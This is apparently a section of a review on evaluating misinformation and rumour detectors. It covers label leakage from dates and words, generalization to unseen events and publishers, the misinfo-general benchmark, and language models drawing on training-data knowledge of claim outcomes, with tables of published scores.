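Thibault and colleagues extended the test to many more datasets in a survey presented at the KDD conference in August 2025. The survey covers 36 datasets of short claims and nine of longer texts, but only 19 of the 45 had tweet IDs or dates. For these, they trained a random forest on the first three digits of the tweet ID or, where a dataset had dates, on the number of days since its first item. They ran a similar test with words, training a forest on only the 40 most frequent words in each dataset after excluding ones like "the".

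The next table shows the macro F1 scores for every dataset they flagged on either test. They had converted the labels to true and false, so guessing scores about 50. This also means the figures for Twitter15 and Twitter16 aren't comparable with those from 2021.

| Dataset | Date | Frequent words |
|---|---|---|
| BanFakeNews | 98.3 | 91.8 |
| Twitter16 | 95.9 | 66.4 |
| ISOT Fake News | 87.7 | 91.8 |
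| Twitter15 | 85.6 | 62.2 |
| TI-CNN | 78.1 | 89.1 |
| Rumors | 74.2 | 45.6 |
| MediaEval | 72.2 | not tested |
| ClaimsKG | 62.3 | 44.0 |
| FibVID | 62.2 | 53.3 |
| X-Fact | 61.5 | 45.8 |
| IFND | no dates | 82.2 |
| MM-COVID | no dates | 77.1 |
| BenjaminPoliticalNews | no dates | 72.2 |
| TruthSeeker2023 | no dates | 66.8 |
| Celebrity | no dates | 64.0 |
| CT-FAN | no dates | 62.2 |
| CoAID | 48.3 | 60.9 |

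Twitter16 is therefore an extreme case, but other datasets share the problem. ClaimsKG, FibVID and X-Fact are borderline because Thibault and colleagues mark them as failing in their summary table but leave them out when they discuss the affected datasets. Words can also predict labels in absurd ways. In TruthSeeker2023, all 2,584 tweets that mention Harris are false, as are 99.6% of those that mention Biden, while 63% of those that mention Trump are true. A detector trained on this data could easily end up with a political bias its designers didn't intend.

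GPT-4 did far worse than prediction from the date on the two Twitter benchmarks. It was not trained on these datasets, so it could not learn their particular clues. It scored 66.5 on Twitter15 and 55.8 on Twitter16 without web search, and 57.7 and 49.2 with it. Thibault and colleagues regard these lower scores as more realistic.

Another reason for low scores is that many claims don't contain enough information to judge. Eight people labelled 1,230 claims from 29 datasets, and a language model labelled 8,700. All nine labelled at least half of the claims as impossible to assess without a search. One example attributes rising COVID-19 cases to more testing but doesn't give a place or date, so even a search wouldn't settle it. In most of the claims datasets, more than a quarter of the examples couldn't be judged even with a search. The human annotators agreed only 77% of the time, so the share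 for any single dataset is rough. A text-only classifier that scores well on such claims must be using other clues, as with RoBERTa on LIAR-New.

The labels can also make a good detector score poorly. Two annotators read GPT-4's explanations for 100 answers that disagreed with LIAR-New's labels, and agreed that 55 were valid. In one case, PolitiFact had rated a statement false because it came from a fake video, but the statement didn't mention the video. Thibault and colleagues conclude that accuracy and F1 alone are no longer adequate for comparing systems that only return a label with systems that explain their answers.

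Pelrine, Danovitch and Rabbany propose that every paper on a new detector include an Evaluation Quality Assurance, even if it is only a paragraph in the methods section. Researchers would read at least 25 random examples that their detector got right and 25 that it got wrong. Preferably, they would also test whether dates or words give away the labels, and check for claims that nobody could judge. They would then report any problems they couldn't rule out, such as all their data coming from one country. Reading 50 examples takes little time and would reveal many unanswerable claims and questionable labels. It probably wouldn't reveal a problem like the one in Twitter16, where each tweet looks ordinary and the pattern appears only when someone compares the dates of hundreds of them.

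## Whether detectors work on events and sources they have not seen

Pelrine and colleagues place their tasks on a range, according to how much the test data has in common with the training data.

"In-topic" tasks are at one end, where the training and test data cover the same subject, as in WNUT-2020 and the four versions of PHEME that mix events. A real use is finding tweets that link 5G to COVID-19 after people have labelled many of them. Datasets like PolitiFact are in the middle, because their examples share a domain but differ in topic. A fact-checking site would be in this position if it trained a detector on old political claims and used it to screen claims about a new bill. "Cross-domain" tasks are at the far end, where the training and test data share only their labels. Anyone who wants to catch misinformation about a new event has this problem.

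The plain language models did very well on known topics and badly on the unrelated event. Their results between these extremes were mixed, as they won on GossipCop and lost on PolitiFact. Pelrine and colleagues therefore advise researchers to work out where their task falls in this range. A fine-tuned language model may be all they need for a known topic, or at least a strong baseline, but a high score on familiar events is little help in choosing a detector for a new one.

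### The Charlie Hebdo test

Two versions of PHEME provide the evidence for the far end of the range. They differ only in whether the training data also includes the test event, the Charlie Hebdo attack. The scores are macro F1.

| Detector | Events mixed | Charlie Hebdo held out |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 87.7 | 29.0 |
| COVID-Twitter-BERT | 84.6 | 27.9 |
| DeCLUTR | 83.7 | 30.2 |
| BERTweet | 81.8 | 29.0 |
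| BERT | 81.2 | 24.2 |
| Funnel Transformer | 79.4 | 28.7 |
| ALBERT | 71.1 | 29.4 |
| BERT-Tiny | 67.3 | 36.5 |
| ELMo | 65.8 | 30.3 |
| VRoC (published method) | 66.7 | 51.3 |

Random guessing among three equally common labels would score about 33, so eight of the nine language models did no better than guessing. Pelrine and colleagues think the models overfitted to the topics they trained on. BERT-Tiny, the smallest of the nine, did best on the new event, possibly because it had less capacity to memorise the training stories. The order of the models means little, since this was a single run on a single event, but the size of the fall is harder to dismiss because it happened to all nine.

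VRoC lost only 15 points. Pelrine and colleagues write in their discussion that methods like VRoC avoid the failure by using information beyond the content, but elsewhere they correctly describe its input as text. *VRoC* (Cheng, Nazarian and Bogdan, 2020) describes a model that receives only the text of a tweet. An encoder compresses the tweet into a short vector, and a decoder is trained to reconstruct the tweet from it. A classifier predicts the label from the same vector, and its errors also adjust the encoder, so the vector has to be useful for both reconstruction and classification.

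Cheng and colleagues attribute VRoC's performance on new events to the compression. A version without the joint training scored 50.3 on Charlie Hebdo, close to the full model's 51.3, which fits that explanation. VRoC also scored 48.4 in their more general leave-one-event-out test, so its result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of event. A text-only detector can therefore do better than guessing on a new event, though 51.3 is still a poor score.

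Detectors seem to transfer to new events much better when they separate rumours from non-rumours than when they judge whether a rumour is true. On the easier task of separating rumours from non-rumours, BERT scored 70.7 when Mu and colleagues held out PHEME events, compared with 84.8 on random splits. The wording of a tweet may show that someone is passing on an unconfirmed story, but it is less useful for predicting whether the story will prove true.

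### Retests on more events

Wu and Hooi, who cite the 2021 paper, repeated the comparison with hundreds of events. They tested four language models and four detectors that use replies, users or patterns of sharing, and averaged 20 runs of each. The table shows the eight detectors' range of accuracy on mixed and event-separated splits. Each of the three datasets has four equally common labels, so guessing would be about 25% accurate.

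| Benchmark | Events | Events mixed | Events separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 298 | 74.0–89.2% | 30.5–42.8% |
| Twitter16 | 182 | 72.7–90.2% | 28.8–44.3% |
| PHEME (973 tweets) | 9 | 58.3–69.2% | 37.3–43.4% |

This shows that Charlie Hebdo was not an unusual case, and that the specialised detectors did poorly even with extra context. On Twitter15, a simple network that averaged the word counts of a tweet and its replies reached 48.7%, higher than all eight specialised detectors.

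Mu and colleagues split the data by date instead. Their detectors trained on the earliest 70% of posts and were tested on the latest 20%, with the rest used for tuning. They reduced every dataset to two labels, so guessing scores about 50. These are the F1 scores for BERT:

| Benchmark | Random split | Chronological split |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 87.9 | 52.9 |
| Twitter16 | 91.5 | 47.2 |
| PHEME | 84.8 | 73.7 |
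| Weibo | 91.2 | 87.5 |

In Weibo, a dataset of 4,664 posts from the Chinese social network, and in Twitter16, posts with one label come from a different period than posts with the other. Mu and colleagues therefore had to sort the posts by date within each label. This split puts each label's older posts in training and its newer ones in testing, but a post's date is still linked to its label.

They suggest that time matters less in larger datasets, but their later paper, *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets* (Mu, Song and colleagues, 2023), makes that doubtful. It included a second Weibo dataset, with 6,068 posts, on which BERT's accuracy fell from 92.0% to 73.8% when the test posts were the newest. On the first Weibo dataset, accuracy fell only from 91.8% to 88.9%, but it dropped to 80.9% when BERT was trained on the newest posts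 and tested on the oldest. The small loss on the first dataset may therefore be due to the particular posts that were newest in it.

The follow-up mainly tested whether context protects a detector. A graph network that follows the replies to a tweet fell from 83.8% to 41.5% on Twitter15, with four labels. But on the first Weibo dataset, a detector that reads the post and its comments fell only from 95.5% to 94.6%. When Mu and colleagues removed the posts and left only the comments, it still classified 93.8% of the newest examples correctly. Comments on false rumours contained many words such as "false" and "truth", so the detector could probably rely on readers who had already debunked the story. That can work on a new event, but only after enough readers have responded.

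### How much copied posts explain

Random splits put near-identical posts in both the training and test sets, which alone could explain the high scores. Mu and colleagues counted the test posts that differed from some training post by no more than about 20 characters. In the random split of Twitter15, 35 of the 149 test posts did, and BERT classified all 35 correctly. In the chronological split, three of 148 did.

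Yet the copies directly account for little of the difference. BERT got 137 of the 149 posts right (91.9%), and 102 of 114 (89.5%) without the 35 copies. On the chronological split its accuracy was 57.4%, so removing the copies closes about 2 points of a gap of more than 34. For Twitter16, removing the copies lowers accuracy from 94.0% to 93.0%, compared with 58.5% on the chronological split.

Counting copies misses posts that tell the same story in different words. Mu and colleagues measured this broader overlap by comparing vocabulary. In Twitter15, the training and test posts shared 19.6% of their combined vocabulary under a random split and 11.2% under a chronological one. Across their datasets and splits, overlap had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy, although that figure mixes languages and datasets that differ in other ways. Wu and Hooi's splits are better evidence because no story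 appears in both the training and test data, however it is worded. Accuracy on Twitter15 and Twitter16 roughly halved under these splits, so most of the lost performance probably came from recognising stories.

### Clues from the source

Even when the training and test data cover different events, a detector can still rely on learning who tends to post what. Pelrine and colleagues tested dates and keywords but not sources. According to *Yesterday's News* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2024), Zhou and colleagues (2021) studied news sites and found that detectors tend to overfit to the quirks of publishers more than to the content of articles. The problem is worst in datasets that give every article its publisher's label.

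Wu and Hooi found a related clue: the collections merged into Twitter15 and Twitter16 differ in how much attention their tweets received and for how long. They trained a random forest using only each tweet's number of comments and reposts and the length of time these covered. With events separated, the forest reached 44.2% on Twitter15 and 55.6% on Twitter16, more than any of the eight detectors. On PHEME, which comes from a single source, it got 26.9%, close to guessing.

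Their own remedy also relies on sources. It collects the available posts by a tweet's publisher, extracts a vector that represents the publisher's style, and adds it to the tweet's representation. With events separated, the best versions reached 61.8% on Twitter15, 64.9% on Twitter16 and 46.3% on PHEME, which is 19, 21 and 3 points higher than the best of the eight detectors.

It is hard to tell how much of this is generalization. Wu and Hooi compare the method to a human fact-checker who reads a user's homepage before judging a post, and a user's past false posts are reasonable evidence about the next one. But they show that most publishers in Twitter15 have tweets under only one label, and they describe separating events but not publishers. If a publisher appears in both training and testing, the detector can recognise the account and repeat its usual label. The much smaller gain on PHEME,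 where no merging took place, strengthens the suspicion that it does.

The method also did well when trained on Twitter15 and tested on Twitter16, scoring 64.0% after Wu and Hooi removed shared events. But the two datasets draw on similar collections, so a test on publishers absent from training is still needed to show whether the method works on new sources. Until someone runs that test, the result supports using the method on new stories from known accounts, but provides little evidence about new accounts.

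### A wider review and a larger benchmark

Few researchers test detectors on events and sources they have not seen. In *SoK*, Xiao and Mayer (2025) reviewed 248 papers on misinformation detection. Researchers had tested fewer than 10% of the methods on data from the time of the study, and fewer than 5% in real time. In 42% of the papers on news articles, detectors were trained and tested on the same topic.

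Xiao and Mayer also reproduced the published results of three detectors, but could run only one on new data. That detector, a neural network by Nasir and colleagues that classifies news articles, had an accuracy of 99.5% on the ISOT dataset, where every true article came from Reuters. Its accuracy was 72.7% on 100 new, true articles from Reuters and 67.3% on 100 from The New York Times. Xiao and Mayer then falsified half the articles in each set by changing names, negating verbs and altering statistics. Accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing.

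The edits preserved the style of the articles, so a detector with no way to check facts had little chance of catching them. The test still shows that the network's 99.5% score can't have come from checking facts. The detailed error rates are less trustworthy. According to them, the network rejected every unedited Reuters article in the half-falsified set, which is impossible if it had accepted most of the same articles before.

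The other replications found that the detectors relied on less information than their original descriptions suggested. A detector of troll accounts on Reddit depended mostly on one of its six features, how often an account commented on posts where known trolls had also commented. On 11 of 12 test sets, a detector of unreliable websites did about as well with text alone as with all its information.

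*Yesterday's News* by Verhoeven and colleagues (final version July 2026) tests generalization on a larger scale. It introduces misinfo-general, a benchmark of 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers between 2017 and 2022. Each article takes its label, reliable or unreliable, from a rating of its publisher. The researchers fine-tuned parts of the language model DeBERTa and held out one kind of data at a time. They scored the model with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect classification.

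| What the test data contains | Familiar data | Held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| Other years, same publishers | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| A new event (COVID-19) | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| New topics | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| New publishers | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Conspiracy and pseudoscience publishers | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| "Questionable" publishers | 0.43 | 0.23 |

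The COVID-19 result does not contradict the Charlie Hebdo test, because the tasks differ. PHEME labels stories, and a new event brings new stories, whereas misinfo-general labels publishers, and publishers seen in training also wrote about COVID-19. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that established publishers covered the pandemic much as they had covered earlier events. The training data also included articles on other subjects from the pandemic years, so the detector didn't have to work on articles from a later period than its training data.

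Performance fell most when the training data left out a whole class of publisher. A detector trained on left-leaning and centrist publishers did little better than guessing on right-leaning ones. Verhoeven and colleagues had removed names and other text that identified publishers, which they report made it difficult to recognise a publisher from an article. The detector may therefore have learned broader patterns of style or subject that go with reliability among left-leaning and centrist publishers but not among right-leaning ones.

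### Language models that already know the outcome

Even without fine-tuning, a large language model may have been pretrained on text that reveals how a test story turned out. Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues built LIAR-New because of this risk. Mu and colleagues had already noted that BERT was pretrained after their benchmarks were created, so even a chronological split doesn't guarantee that a model's pretraining data contains nothing about the test period.

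Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, measured two forms of hindsight: evidence published after a claim, and outcomes a model learned in training. To measure the first, they recovered publication dates for the evidence in two fact-checking benchmarks, AVeriTeC and QuanTemp++. They then had the language model Qwen3-14B judge each claim twice, once with only the evidence they could date to before the claim and once with no date limit.

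On AVeriTeC, accuracy rose from 78.2% to 84.4% when the model could use later evidence. Much of that gain has another cause. For 1,361 of the 2,513 claims, Lu and Setiawan found no evidence they could date to before the claim, so the first test gave the model nothing to read:

| AVeriTeC claims | Number | Earlier evidence only | All evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dated earlier evidence | 1,361 | 74.6% | 83.5% |
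| Some dated earlier evidence | 1,152 | 82.4% | 85.5% |

Strict hindsight accounts for at most about 1.4 of the 6.3 points. Lu and Setiawan attribute 3.1 points to it, but that is the gain within the second group, which holds only 46% of the claims. The 1.4 is an upper limit because some of the evidence they excluded may have been old but undated. On QuanTemp++, the effect on accuracy was only 0.05 points. About 4% of its evidence came from after the claim, and for 70% of claims the model received the same five pieces of evidence in both tests.

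To test whether the model was remembering outcomes, they gave it 2,554 AVeriTeC claims without evidence, then repeated the test with placeholders for names, places, dates and other such details. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 71.0% to 67.8%, but the lower figure was no better than rejecting every claim. The share of true claims the model accepted fell from 42.1% to 13.1%, and the share of false claims it rejected rose from 84.6% to 93.7%. These changes nearly cancelled out in the overall accuracy because most of the claims were false.

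A claim without names is also harder for anyone to judge, so Lu and Setiawan ran the same test on GPT-2-XL as a control. Its training data ended in 2017, before almost all the claims. GPT-2-XL accepted 39.4% of true claims before the masking and 68.6% after, and its confidence shifted by about the same amount for true and false claims. Qwen's confidence fell three times as much on true claims as on false ones, as expected if the names had helped it recall what happened.

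The control is imperfect because GPT-2-XL is a much weaker model. It was less accurate than always answering "false", and may have had too little information of any kind to lose. Names can also cue legitimate background information, such as who held an office when someone made the claim. The experiment is good evidence that Qwen relied on information from its training about the people and places in a claim, but it can't separate what a fact-checker would have known at the time from later information about the outcome.
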